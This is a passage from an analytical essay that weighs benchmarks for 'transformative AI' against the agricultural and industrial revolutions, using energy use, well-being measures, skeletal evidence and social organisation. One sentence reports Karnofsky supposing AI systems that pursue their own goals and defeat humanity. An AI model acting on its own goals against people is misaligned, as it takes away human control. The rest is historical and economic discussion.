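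Another objection to choosing energy, from *CarwilBJ's Twitter Archive*, is that energy capture and war-making capacity are "essentially the Industrial Revolution's metrics for itself". That seems fair for the per-person figure. Industrial societies stood out for burning enormous quantities of coal, so a measure of fuel per person is bound to favor them.

### Data centers in the world's energy use

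In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and projects that they will use 950 in 2030. These totals include data centers that do no AI work. Data centers built mainly for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and the IEA expects their electricity use to triple by 2030.

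The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust to recent shocks* (2026), and data centers accounted for about 1.7% of it. Their share of all energy is smaller, because people also burn fuel directly in vehicles, boilers and furnaces. Global final energy consumption, the energy that reaches users, is about 430 exajoules, based on the IEA's statement that 13 exajoules is 3% of it. Data centers used about 1.7 exajoules, or 0.4%. Morris's definition would also count the fuel lost as heat in power stations, which raises the share somewhat.

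In Morris's units, data centers use about 140 kcal per person per day worldwide, and the 430 exajoules come to about 34,000 kcal. The second figure leaves out food and losses in power stations, so it understates energy capture, but the world average still appears to be far below Morris's American figure.

Matching the industrial rise in Morris's Western series would take a sixfold increase in energy per person. Under Karnofsky's wording, AI would only have to match the smaller revolution, which could mean the 1.6-fold rise of early farming. Even that would take about 20,000 extra kcal per person per day, nearly 150 times what data centers use now.

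The energy AI uses directly is only part of its effect on energy demand, because a richer world would also travel, build and manufacture more. The IEA estimates that economic growth driven by AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%. The increase is small because the agency expects the extra growth mostly in rich countries and in knowledge-intensive services, where growth takes less additional energy. But the estimate adds up the productivity gains AI might bring task by task, so it is of little use for predicting energy demand in a world where AI replaces most workers.

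Data centers' small share of energy use could grow. If their electricity use kept increasing by 17% a year, in about 35 years they would use as much energy as the whole world does today. The IEA doesn't expect this, citing shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections that are already holding back construction, but it sees a chance of faster growth after 2030.

### Whether AI needs more energy to transform society

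AI could take over a lot of work without changing total energy use much. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, AI could do ten times as many of the same tasks each year as the year before, using the same amount of electricity. But people are moving to more demanding uses, such as video generation and AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. AI's total energy use is growing, but it is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

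Data centers draw an average of about 55 gigawatts, enough to power the bodies of some 480 million people at Turchin's figure of 115 watts each. If AI systems could do as much mental work per watt as a person, the data centers of 2025 could match a workforce of hundreds of millions on less than 1% of the world's energy. Nobody knows how AI and people actually compare in work per watt, and the ratio must differ enormously between tasks. But this rough calculation suggests that replacing much of the world's office work needn't require a rise in energy use like the one coal brought.

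Energy figures also understate how much past technologies have changed life. Kander and colleagues cite an estimate that the average Briton uses 6,500 times as much artificial light as in 1800. Energy per person in Morris's leading region rose only sixfold over a similar period. In Europe, energy use per person has been roughly level since about 1970, while the economy kept growing and computers spread to nearly every workplace.

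Morris accepts this point. By his estimates, information technology improved eighty-fold and war-making capacity fifty-fold in the twentieth century, while energy per person rose two and a half times. He writes that energy alone "distorts the shape of history" after the Industrial Revolution, and he uses it as only one part of a combined index.

AI might reduce energy use. The IEA thinks that known applications, such as better control of industrial processes, could save over 13 exajoules by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. That is more than seven times what data centers used in 2025. If energy capture were the benchmark, these savings would count against AI, even though the people who made them would be no worse off.

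The best reply is that AI would spread beyond data centers. Steam power mattered because machines took over physical work, and Kander and colleagues count the replacement of muscle by fuel among the changes that created the modern world. AI that designed and ran factories, mines and fleets of robots could extend that replacement to the physical work people still do.

The robots themselves might not need much energy. A billion robots, each drawing 500 watts day and night, would use about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year, which is about 15% of the world's electricity but less than 4% of its energy. The larger demand would come from their work, since making steel and cement, heating new buildings and moving goods all take energy whether people or robots do the work.

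The extra energy this would take depends on how fast output grew and how efficiently people used energy. Kander and colleagues put average income in Western Europe at eighteen times its 1820 level, while energy use in Morris's series rose sixfold. Together, these figures suggest that each unit of output now takes about a third as much energy as it did in 1820. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output almost fourteenfold. Even if efficiency improved as much in that decade as it has since 1820, energy use would still rise more than fourfold.

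## Human well-being as the benchmark

Human well-being is a more direct benchmark than energy capture, which measures how much a society can do but not how well its people live. By the well-being benchmark, AI is transformative if it changes how well people live as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The Alignment Forum's glossary interprets "transformative" this way. Muehlhauser's 2017 study, a personal project, is the fullest attempt to show how large such a change would be.

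### Muehlhauser's six measures

Muehlhauser first listed what he considered the main aspects of well-being: how people feel about their lives, their health, their economic situation, their social ties, and their power to live the kind of life they want. He divided that power into energy, technology and political freedom. Then he looked for measures of each aspect that had estimates going back to about 1000 BCE.

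| Measure | Why he chose it | Basis of his figures before about 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | It combines the effects of hunger, disease, accidents and violence | A slowly rising line between 25 and 30 years, the usual view of historians |
| GDP per head | Higher output lets people buy more and pays for schools and health care | DeLong's estimates |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Extra money helps the poorest most | A nearly flat line, because almost everyone was extremely poor |
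| Energy capture per person | More energy makes almost any goal easier to reach | Morris's estimates for the leading regions |
| War-making capacity | It is a stand-in for technological power in general | Morris's scores for the leading regions |
| Share of people living in democracies | Democracies respond better to their citizens and protect more of their rights | Zero, because the dataset starts in 1800 |

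Muehlhauser admits that war-making capacity is an odd measure of well-being. He argues that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods, and one that can mass-produce chemical weapons can probably make fertilizer and penicillin too. Historical evidence of it is also unusually good, since chroniclers recorded wars, many cultures buried men with their weapons, and fortifications survive.

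By his figures, global life expectancy varied by perhaps 5 years before industrialization, then rose by about 36 years to roughly 66 in 2000. For comparison, he cites an estimate that curing every cancer would add 2.83 years to US life expectancy. GDP per person reached $6,539 in 2000 (in 1990 dollars), 33 times its highest level before 1800. Without DeLong's fourfold adjustment for better goods, the rise would be about eightfold.

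On Muehlhauser's charts, all six measures change little for most of 2,800 years and then improve sharply soon after 1800. The flat part is partly an assumption, because he drew the early lines for life expectancy and poverty to match a general view of the past and set democracy at zero for years that his source doesn't cover. The energy and war-making figures both depend on one historian's judgment. For GDP per head, DeLong's estimates fall between 1000 and 1300, while those used in Karnofsky's *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* rise by about 20%.

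These problems affect the details of the early curves far more than the size of the later rise. Every regional estimate of ancient or medieval life expectancy that Muehlhauser found was below 45 years, and most were far below that, so world averages of 60 years or more were new.

A bigger weakness is that Muehlhauser found no long-run data on happiness or social ties, which researchers have measured only recently. People who live today in conditions like those before the Industrial Revolution report much lower well-being than the median person, which suggests that happiness has risen. But people get used to their circumstances, and people in the past may have adapted to theirs. He thinks it is hard to say whether a chart of happiness would look like his other charts.

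He also tried to estimate how many people were enslaved, since he thinks freedom from slavery would be the best single measure of political freedom. His view of when slavery declined changed several times as he read. In France, serfdom had almost entirely replaced slavery by about 1200, so the main decline seemed to come long before industrialization. Then he learned that slavery had continued and perhaps grown in the Islamic world, that many serfs were arguably little freer than slaves, and that the worldwide campaign for abolition more or less began in Britain after 1800. He collected regional estimates but ran out of time to combine them into a world series.

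### Plagues, wars and the question of cause

The deadliest catastrophes are barely visible on Muehlhauser's charts. He estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population between 1345 and 1353, that the First World War killed 0.8%, and that the Second World War killed 2.9%. The Second World War, which he estimates killed more people than any other event, is only a small kink in the curve of world population. As far as he can tell, life expectancy returned to roughly its old level after each major catastrophe.

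The death tolls are rough estimates. His figure for the Black Death, about 38 million, is the geometric mean of a low estimate of 21 million and a high one of 68 million, so the plague could have killed from about 5% to 18% of the world's population. But even the high estimate wouldn't change his conclusion, because he is comparing lasting changes in how people lived, and the survivors' descendants lived much as their ancestors had.

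He is much less sure what caused the improvement after 1800. He assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause, but calls this "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove". Most of the improvement came after the British Industrial Revolution. He suggests this may be because industry took decades to spread and often decades more to benefit ordinary people.

Causes other than industrialization probably contributed to the gains in well-being. Smallpox vaccination, which began in 1796, had little to do with steam engines. Karnofsky notes that homicide rates in parts of Europe had been falling since about 1300, so at least one improvement began centuries before the Industrial Revolution.

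The cause of the gain in life expectancy matters for the benchmark because Karnofsky's definition concerns a transition that AI "precipitates". If AI has to match what industry did for life expectancy, the benchmark is only the part of the 36-year gain that industry caused, and nobody knows how large that part is. Comparing AI with everything that happened after 1800 would avoid this problem, but the benchmark would then no longer be the Industrial Revolution alone.

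### The height of early farmers

Muehlhauser considers the agricultural revolution perhaps the best candidate for a change comparable in size to the industrial revolution, but his measures provide little evidence about it. In the figures Karnofsky uses, GDP per head grew by less than 15% in all of history before 500 BCE. Most other evidence on how early farmers lived comes from skeletons.

Height is a common stand-in for health, because children who are often hungry or ill tend to become shorter adults. Wells and Stock cite a systematic review in which 14 analyses, covering populations in Africa, Asia, Europe, the Middle East and the Americas, found that height declined around the beginning of farming. They also mention places where height stayed the same or rose. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) examined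 407 skeletons from central and southeastern Europe. They describe impaired growth among early farmers, followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

Early farmers could have been short without being unhealthy. Genes explain about 80% of the differences in height within many modern populations. Migrants brought farming to much of Europe, and *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that Europe's hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that genetic height fell dramatically when farming arrived. A region's average height could therefore have dropped because genetically shorter people moved in, even if every child ate as well as before.

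Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the effects of genes and living conditions on height. They used DNA and height estimates from the bones of 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. They calculated a genetic height score for each person, then checked whether people in each period were taller or shorter than their scores predicted. After adjusting for these scores, early farmers were 3.82 cm shorter than earlier foragers (P = 0.040; chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time). The shortfall shrank over the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages.

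The genetic score explains only about 8% of the variation in height in this sample, so it could easily miss genetic differences between foragers and migrants. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for each person's overall ancestry, the gap fell to 2.82 cm and was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.12). They think this adjustment goes too far, because it partly counts the same genes twice. But the sample includes just 23 foragers, and a larger study by Cox and colleagues found similar average heights among Europe's last foragers and first farmers.

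They also examined bones and teeth for marks that illness or hunger in childhood can leave. Fourteen of 18 early farmers had at least one such mark, as did 12 of 13 people from the Bronze Age. Height had already recovered by the Bronze Age, so it and these marks seem to reflect partly different things. Only five foragers had skulls complete enough for the same test, too few for a useful comparison.

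In most of the seven regions studied in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023), bodies had begun to shrink before anyone farmed. This timing is harder to reconcile with a simple story in which farming made people ill. The researchers compared 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites. They arranged them by date instead of sorting them into foragers and farmers, since many communities both foraged and farmed for thousands of years.

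Later trends in height varied by region. In the Levant, where farming began earliest, men became shorter between about 20,000 and 9,000 years ago, and then their height stayed roughly level for 6,000 years. Height was also fairly stable in China but fell in South Asia. It rose in central and northern Europe around the time genes for digesting milk in adulthood were spreading.

In *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues (2023) found a similar long decline in height in Italy and the surrounding islands. The decline became steeper about 9,000 years ago, some 900 years before farming arrived, and average height was lowest about 1,600 years after farming arrived. Farming therefore can't have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. Chemical traces in the bones also show no clear change in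 diet. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that early farmers' bodies may have put more energy into fighting infections or having children, leaving less for growth. If more births were the main reason, shorter adults would be weak evidence that people's lives were worse.

### Disease, work and length of life

The evidence on disease points more clearly toward harm, though it comes mostly from periods long after farming began. Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025), in *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, searched for the DNA of microbes in the remains of 1,313 people who lived in Europe and Asia over some 37,000 years. They detected most types of pathogen throughout that time, but found no diseases that spread from animals until about 6,500 years ago, with a peak about 5,000 years ago. Their oldest cases of plague are 5,300 to 5,700 years old. They conclude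 that keeping livestock increased the burden of infectious disease.

That is probably right, but 6,500 years ago is more than 4,000 years after the first farming in the Fertile Crescent. One of the earliest people with an animal-borne infection was a hunter-gatherer in Denmark, and the later spread of these diseases coincided with migrations of herders from the Eurasian steppe. The method also misses some diseases. Sikora and colleagues couldn't reliably identify brucellosis, although *Paleopathology Meets Public Health* describes DNA of the bacterium that causes it from an 8,000-year-old sheep. Early farmers may have caught such infections without leaving detectable traces.

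Farmers may have worked longer hours as well. *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time* (Dyble, Thorley and colleagues) examines the Agta of the Philippines, some of whom forage while others also grow rice. It estimates that those who mainly farm work about 30 hours a week, compared with about 20 for those who forage. But Kraft and colleagues found that foragers and small-scale crop growers spent about the same time getting food. How much leisure foragers have also depends on what counts as work. *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* puts total work in the least commercial societies at about 45 hours a week for men and nearly 55 for women.

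Life expectancy would be the most useful evidence, since it is one of Muehlhauser's six measures, but estimates for foragers differ by about 15 years. Karnofsky cites a study that puts life expectancy among present-day foragers at around 35 years, close to the figure for eighteenth-century Sweden. Estimates from prehistoric skeletons are nearer to 20. (These averages are low mainly because so many children died. Sikora and colleagues note that until about 1850, roughly half of all children died before the age of 15.)

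The same study gives a reason to doubt mortality estimates based on skeletons. These estimates imply that prehistoric people aged 45 died at more than seven times the rate of modern foragers of that age. That gap is larger than the one between modern foragers and captive chimpanzees, which is hard to believe given how genetically similar prehistoric people and modern foragers are. Modern foragers may be an imperfect guide too, since many have some contact with medicine and trade.

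Life expectancy in ancient Rome was probably between 20 and 30 years, and historians can say little more than that. People in this farming society lived 5 to 15 years less than foragers if foragers lived 35 years on average, but may have lived up to 10 years longer if foragers averaged only 20. This uncertainty is larger than all the variation Muehlhauser allows for between 1000 BCE and the Industrial Revolution.

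### Karnofsky's guess that life got worse

Karnofsky guesses that quality of life "declined noticeably" with the rise of agriculture. He bases this mainly on social changes. He thinks more people came to live under permanent rulers, some as slaves, and that the rate of violent death perhaps doubled. He finds no clear short-run benefit for the average person to offset these harms. Average height seems to have changed little, and he thinks the evidence suggests the same for infant and child mortality, although Bocquet-Appel inferred a steep rise in deaths among early farmers.

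The guess depends on how people lived before farming. Karnofsky assumes about 75% of them belonged to nomadic groups with little formal hierarchy, simply because 75% is the midpoint between 50% and 100%. If many foragers already lived in settled villages with chiefs and slaves, farming made less difference than he thinks.

He says he could easily change his mind. If he came to trust the low estimates of prehistoric life expectancy, he might conclude that health had improved throughout history. New data on happiness could persuade him that foragers lived better than people do today. For now, he thinks life is better than it has ever been, and that nearly all the clear improvement came in the last few centuries.

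His view seems reasonable but weakly supported. The skeletons don't show a general collapse in health when farming began, and the best evidence for new diseases comes from thousands of years later. But there is also little evidence that the average early farmer lived better than a forager, and almost all of it comes from the skeletal estimates of life expectancy.

### Improvement or change in either direction

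If Karnofsky's guess is right, the two revolutions he named together in 2016 moved average well-being in opposite directions. The population grew about 200-fold over the farming era, so total well-being could have risen even if the average fell, provided that most people's lives were good on balance.

Because the two revolutions may have had opposite effects on well-being, we have to choose between two kinds of benchmark. A benchmark of improvement counts only gains, so the agricultural revolution might not qualify. AI could match the Industrial Revolution on this benchmark by raising global life expectancy by 36 years, to about 110.

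If the benchmark counts both gains and losses in well-being, the agricultural revolution can qualify whether life got better or worse. It may be a low benchmark, though, because even a loss of 5 to 15 years of life expectancy would be less than half the industrial revolution's gain.

Counting change in either direction fits Karnofsky's definition better, since a transition can be for the worse. Muehlhauser also uses "transformative" to cover both directions. He describes a possible "reverse industrial revolution", in which a catastrophe returns human well-being to roughly its pre-industrial level or lower within a century or two. Human extinction would be the most extreme case.

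To estimate how deadly a smaller catastrophe would have to be to interrupt the improvement in well-being, Muehlhauser started with the First World War and the 1918 flu. Together they killed about 4.1% of the world's population, but the improvement continued. Somewhat arbitrarily, he decided he would begin to worry seriously at about four times that share, which he rounded to 15%. Today that would be over 1.2 billion people.

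He knows of no event in recorded history that quickly killed more than 10% of humanity, so he had no precedent for checking the threshold. But by his own high estimate, the Black Death killed about 18%, and no lasting decline followed. He doubts that we can learn much about the present from medieval disasters, because it may be easier to derail fast progress than to escape permanently from a Malthusian economy. No modern catastrophe of that size has tested either possibility.

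A negative transformation could also happen with far fewer deaths. Muehlhauser gives the example of global authoritarian rule, which AI surveillance could help sustain.

On some of the six measures, AI now has much more room to do harm than good. The share of people in extreme poverty, for example, has fallen from nearly everyone to about one in ten, so AI cannot reduce it by as much as the industrial revolution did. AI could at most lift that remaining tenth out of poverty, but a collapse could push billions back into it.

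The six measures all improved after 1800, but Muehlhauser points out that they could easily have varied independently. Early farmers captured more energy than foragers, yet they may have been less healthy and less free. If AI made people much richer but ended democracy, an average of the six measures might hardly change, so a benchmark based on well-being has to show each measure separately, including whether it rose or fell.

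## The way of life as the benchmark

People's lives can change greatly without clearly getting better or worse, and measures of well-being would not show such a change. On a qualitative reading of Karnofsky's definition, AI is transformative if it irreversibly changes how most people live, work, settle and govern themselves. This reading includes shifts in family life or political power even if incomes and energy use stay flat. But it has no unit for measuring change, so two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a change is large enough to count as transformative.

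### Karnofsky's "qualitatively different future"

Karnofsky moved toward this reading in *The "most important century" blog post series* (2021), which argues that advanced AI could make this century the most important one in human history. One of its essays, *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, defines transformative AI as AI that could lead to a "new, qualitatively different future". Karnofsky gives the Industrial Revolution as the most recent example of such a change, and the Agricultural Revolution and the emergence of humans as earlier ones. The emergence of humans fits the new wording much better than a numerical benchmark, since nobody would judge it by its effect on world output.

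In a footnote, however, he refers readers who want a fuller definition to Cotra's report, which sets a numerical threshold of a tenfold rise in growth. Permanent rule through AI surveillance, for example, could meet his definition but not Cotra's, because it would need no extra growth.

A summary of the series on Cold Takes uses "qualitatively unfamiliar" instead of "qualitatively different". Unfamiliarity is an easier standard to meet. A Londoner from 1900 would find today's London very unfamiliar, but most working residents still earn wages, buy their food and live under a parliament, as they did in 1900.

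The AI that Karnofsky has in mind would pass either test. He imagines systems that automate everything people do to advance science and technology. They might lead to digital copies of people or to weapons that could wipe out humanity, or they might pursue their own goals and defeat us. A careful definition matters more for smaller changes, such as AI taking over most office work but leaving families, cities and governments much as they are, because anyone would recognize the future Karnofsky describes without one.

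### Childe's model of a revolution

The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe compared farming with industry long before anyone applied the comparison to AI. He first set out his model of three revolutions (neolithic, urban and industrial) in 1936, according to *The Invention of Prehistory and the Rediscovery of Europe*. In *Man Makes Himself* (Childe, 1936), he started from the Industrial Revolution and searched prehistory for similar events, including the change to farming, which he called the neolithic revolution. So the two revolutions that Karnofsky paired look alike partly because Childe modeled his account of the older one on the newer one.

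In *The Urban Revolution*, Childe (1950) defines a revolution as the culmination of a gradual change in a society's economy and organization that caused or accompanied a dramatic rise in population. That rise should appear as an upward bend in the population curve.

Childe chose population because he distrusted judgments about ways of life. He thought it unscientific to ask whether humanity has progressed, because "no two people need give the same answer". People who long for the old countryside forget the vermin in the thatch, and a pickpocket would regard electric light as a step backward. A head count doesn't depend on such preferences, so it let Childe avoid the main objection to the qualitative reading.

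Childe's graph greatly exaggerates how much Britain's population growth sped up after 1750. He put the population at about 6.5 million in 1750 and 16.3 million in 1801, a rise of 150% in 51 years. But the earlier figure seems to cover only England and Wales, while the later one seems to include Scotland and Ireland. The 1801 census counted about 8.9 million people in England and Wales, so the population there rose by less than 40%. That was still about four times as fast as in the eighty years before 1750.

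He had no population figures for early farming. He reasoned that farmers could feed more people by sowing more seed, and that children, a burden to hunters, could weed fields and scare off birds. He also noted that archaeologists had found several hundred times as many human skeletons in Europe from the New Stone Age as from the Old Stone Age, even though the Old Stone Age lasted over a hundred times longer. That comparison probably overstates the population increase, because older bones have had more time to decay.

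Childe distinguished the beginning of farming from the rise of rulers and classes. In a neolithic village of 200 to 400 people, everyone had to help produce food, including the chief, who had to hunt or garden. About 5,000 years ago, irrigated fields along the Nile, the Tigris and Euphrates, and the Indus began to yield enough surplus to support full-time craftsmen, merchants, officials and priests. Peasants handed over the surplus as a tithe or tax, and cities in Sumer, in southern Mesopotamia, grew to between 7,000 and 20,000 people. Childe called this the urban revolution. If he was right, farming changed how people got their food thousands of years before it did much to change how they governed themselves.

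Archaeologists have since rejected much of the model. Frieman (2020) explains in *‘Revolutions So Remote’* that Childe assumed small societies rarely invent anything, so farming had to begin in a few unusually inventive places and spread outward. Genetic and plant evidence instead shows that people in many places domesticated crops over long periods, and that some gave up cultivation before they came to depend on it. Frieman also criticizes the fixed stages of "savagery", "barbarism" and "civilization", which treated industrial Europe as the high point of human development.

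She also argues that scholars single out changes such as planting crops and working metal because those changes matter to us now. The same criticism could apply to Karnofsky's choice of benchmarks. But it is weaker for farming than for most other inventions, because nearly everyone alive depends on crops regardless of what historians consider important.

### Changes in work, settlement and government

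*Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (Morris 2015) compares three types of society by how they get their energy. The table below combines a summary of Morris's account by IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, with Childe's village sizes and rounded figures for the present.

| | Foraging societies | Farming societies | The world today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Nearly everyone helps to get it | Most people farm | About a quarter of workers farm |
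| Settlement | Small mobile groups, in tribes of up to about 500 | Early villages of 200 to 400 people, later some cities of about 1 million | More than half of people live in urban areas, and the largest cities have over 30 million |
| Work | Relatives share it, with different tasks for men and women | Peasant households do most of it, often alongside slaves | About half of workers earn a wage or salary |
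| Property | Few possessions, often shared | Land and other wealth that families keep and pass on | Private wealth, with taxes that redistribute some of it |
| Government | Temporary leaders and decisions by consensus | Usually a king and a small elite above a large peasantry | Equal rights in principle in most countries |

If "most people" means most people in the world, the Industrial Revolution has only recently met the standard. Just over half the people of England and Wales lived in towns by 1851, but the world did not reach that share until about 2007. Only around half of the world's workers earn wages even now, because many people farm or trade on their own account. Anyone who applied the test worldwide in 1900 would have concluded that industry had not yet transformed how people live.

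The columns describe typical cases, and real societies often mixed them. Childe warned against treating farming and settling down as the same change. Fishing and hunting peoples on Canada's Pacific coast lived in villages of large wooden houses, while many early farmers had to move their villages at least every twenty years because they exhausted the soil.

A switch from measuring wealth to measuring income may largely explain why industry appears, in Morris's figures, to have reversed most of the inequality that farming brought. The figures are Gini coefficients, which run from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Morris's averages for wealth are 0.25 among foragers and 0.48 among farmers. He suggests that industrial societies work best at between 0.25 and 0.35, but that range fits incomes after taxes. Wealth is far more unequal in many rich countries,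 and in the United States its Gini coefficient is well above 0.7.

### Whether farming fixed the social order

Morris thinks different sources of energy favor different values. A new source lets populations grow larger and denser. Larger populations need new kinds of organization, and societies whose values suit that organization tend to outcompete the others. Farming depended on large numbers of peasants working under an elite, so people came to see rank as part of the natural order. They also came to accept strict male authority, partly because women had more children and spent more of their lives caring for them. Later, machines made muscle less important, contraception gave people control over family size, and equality gained support.

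In this account, foragers and people today have more in common with each other than either has with farmers. If so, the Industrial Revolution partly undid the political effects of the agricultural one. This complicates a benchmark that requires permanence, because people still farm but the social order of farming societies did not last.

IEET finds the theory plausible but very difficult to test. Archaeological remains reveal little about values, ancient writers were biased, and the foragers whom anthropologists study have had contact with farmers and industrial states. The theory is also hard to refute because Morris treats his three value systems as ideal types and argues that exceptions often support the general pattern. Athens, for example, was a democracy, but only for a privileged group of men who owned land and slaves.

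In *The Dawn of Everything*, Graeber and Wengrow raise a more difficult case. Some foragers in what is now Canada kept slaves, while their neighbors in California did not. Both groups lived on wild food, so their source of energy can't by itself explain the difference. Morris can reply that unequal foraging societies usually arose where wild food was abundant, but that would mean local conditions, rather than foraging itself, shaped the social order.

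Graeber and Wengrow argue that farming didn't commit societies to one social order either. *Resetting History's Dial?* (Scheidel 2022), a critical review of their book, summarizes the evidence. The transition to full farming took about 3,000 years in northern China, 3,000 or 4,000 in the Middle East and 5,000 in Mexico. During that time, people combined crops with hunting, gathering and fishing, and some communities gave up farming. Large projects didn't require farming or kings. At Göbekli Tepe, in what is now Turkey, foragers began erecting huge stone pillars around 9000 BCE, apparently without chiefs. Some early cities lasted for centuries and left no sign of a palace or temple.

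Sapiens' *Do Things Have to Be This Way?* says that many of the first farming communities were relatively free of ranks, and that farming did not "mark an irreversible step toward inequality". Graeber and Wengrow (2018), in *How to change the course of human history*, consider egalitarian cities historically common but egalitarian families rare. A benchmark based on way of life would have to record equality in cities and in households separately, because people can share power in a city and still live under strict authority at home.

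Scheidel accepts that farming developed slowly, but he thinks it still mattered as much as the older accounts claimed. If farming took thousands of years to mature, any inequality it encouraged should have taken thousands of years too. He points out that the earliest large-scale societies all appeared in regions where people had domesticated plants or animals early. Where early domestication did not lead to such societies, the local crops were less productive, hard to store or hard for rulers to seize, like the bananas and taro of New Guinea. Population growth also made it harder to return to foraging, so he calls farming a trap, though one that closed slowly.

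Much of this disagreement is about scale. A village in 6000 BCE could abandon farming and live on wild food, but today's 8 billion people could not. Humanity eventually became permanently dependent on crops, and Scheidel argues persuasively that farming also made large, unequal states much more likely. Graeber and Wengrow's evidence shows that farming still left people considerable choice about how to govern themselves, at least for the first few thousand years.

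### Changes that nobody can reverse

To make the historical comparison clearer, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone looked for something that technological transformations have in common, and they settled on practically irreversible change as the core of any transformation. A change is practically irreversible if, once it has happened, no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources available. They say "practically" because it is very hard to be sure that a change is irreversible in theory.

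A change can become irreversible because people depend on it or because it alters incentives. If someone tried to eliminate electricity, hospitals and international trade would break down and a great many people would probably die. Nuclear weapons changed how great powers approach war, and dismantling every warhead would not erase the knowledge of how to build more.

Both changes seem permanent, yet neither seems as large as the beginning of farming. Even the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is nearly permanent. Better layouts may exist, but so many people have learned this one that a switch is very unlikely. Permanence therefore doesn't measure how large a transformation is.

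Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone base their three levels on how widely a change spreads and how extreme it is. Nuclear weapons had an extreme effect on war and diplomacy but didn't change how most people earn a living. Electricity affected almost every part of life, but in their view it did not by itself change the nature of civilization the way farming did. They call the agricultural and industrial revolutions "production revolutions" to set them apart from smaller technological revolutions.

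Electricity is harder to dismiss. It contributed to the growth that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count as part of the Industrial Revolution, so they are partly comparing a whole with one of its parts. Electrical appliances also reduced housework, which Morris gives as one reason women's lives changed. It isn't obviously false that electricity changed daily life as deeply as steam power did.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone have a partial answer, because they doubt that any single technology has ever caused a production revolution. Groups of technologies, combined with social changes, seem to have caused them. They suggest that AI could be such a group, since it includes language systems, computer vision and robots that learn.

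They also allow their highest level of transformation to include reversing trends once thought irreversible, such as the lasting economic inequality left by colonialism. By that standard, a change that seems permanent can be undone once someone gains the means, and advanced AI might provide those means. Anyone who calls a change permanent should therefore state what technology they are assuming.

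### Checking AI use for breadth, depth and permanence

Childe's worry about the lack of a number still applies to the qualitative reading. One reply is that people can check a change's breadth, depth and permanence separately, even if they can't combine them into one score. Breadth is the share of people whose lives have changed, and depth is how much their food, work, home, community and government have changed. To check permanence, one can ask what would happen if the technology disappeared.

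This makes disagreements more specific but doesn't end them. "Most people" gives a fairly clear threshold for breadth, and we can often describe the consequences of losing a technology. But depth has no such threshold, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's highest level doesn't supply one because it leaves open which metric to use.

Breadth is the easiest check for AI to pass, because AI has spread quickly and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots at work or at home. But in a survey of whether people use AI, someone who wants one recipe a month counts the same as a programmer who relies on it all day. Hours of use would be more informative. For example, if half of all workers used AI for two hours of a 40-hour week, it would be involved in 2.5% of working time. Factory work, by comparison, took up the whole working day and moved it out of the home.

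The change looks fairly shallow so far. Nearly a third of the US adults in Korinek and colleagues' 2026 survey expected AI to save them no time, and even saving a lot of time can leave a way of life intact. Most people who use AI at work still have an employer, a wage and a commute or a home office. At home, a chatbot can plan a meal or help with homework, but it doesn't cook the meal or change who looks after the children.

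AI passes one version of the permanence check and probably fails another. Like nuclear weapons, AI would be hard for any group to remove from the world, because the knowledge of how to build it is widespread and people have copied freely available models onto their own computers. But most people don't yet depend on AI as they depend on electricity. Many of those who use it at work did the same job without it a few years ago and could do so again, though more slowly. That would become less true if employers stopped training people for tasks that AI can do. Muehlhauser's comparison with Britain in 1810 suggests that the change could also become hard to stop well before most people feel its effects.

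AI would clearly pass the depth check if it did nearly all paid work. In the neolithic villages Childe described, everyone had to help produce food. The first cities freed a small class from that work, and industry has since freed about three-quarters of the world's workers from it, though most of them still need other jobs to earn a living. If AI and robots took over those jobs too, most adults would no longer be needed to produce anything, and wages could no longer be the main way people get a share of what an economy makes. Governments that rely on taxing wages would have to find other income. This could happen even if the world economy never grew by 30% a year.

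## How fast and by what steps each revolution unfolded

Farming took thousands of years to become people's main source of food even where it began, whereas Britain industrialized in about a century. Karnofsky's definition doesn't specify whether AI must match the two revolutions in total change, speed, or both.

| | Agricultural revolution | Industrial Revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Independent origins | Six to eleven or more | One |
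| From first signs to dominance | About 3,000 to 5,000 years in regions of origin | About a century in Britain |
| How it spread | In Europe, mainly through migrating farmers, at about 1 km a year | Through copied machines, skilled workers and investment |
| Reversals | Many local ones | Few, though imports ruined hand industries in some countries |
| When people could notice | When farmers settled nearby | Within decades, and soonest for workers whom machines displaced |

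Unlike farming, industry had a single origin. Other countries copied Britain before anyone could learn whether they would have industrialized alone.

### From wild grain to the first states

Wild wheat and rice scatter their grains when ripe, whereas domesticated plants keep theirs until threshing and so depend on people to sow the next crop. If people cut ripe stalks and sow some of the grain they gather, plants that keep their grain will make up a growing share of the field. In 1990, Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies calculated that this selection could domesticate a cereal within 200 years, and perhaps in as few as 20 or 30.

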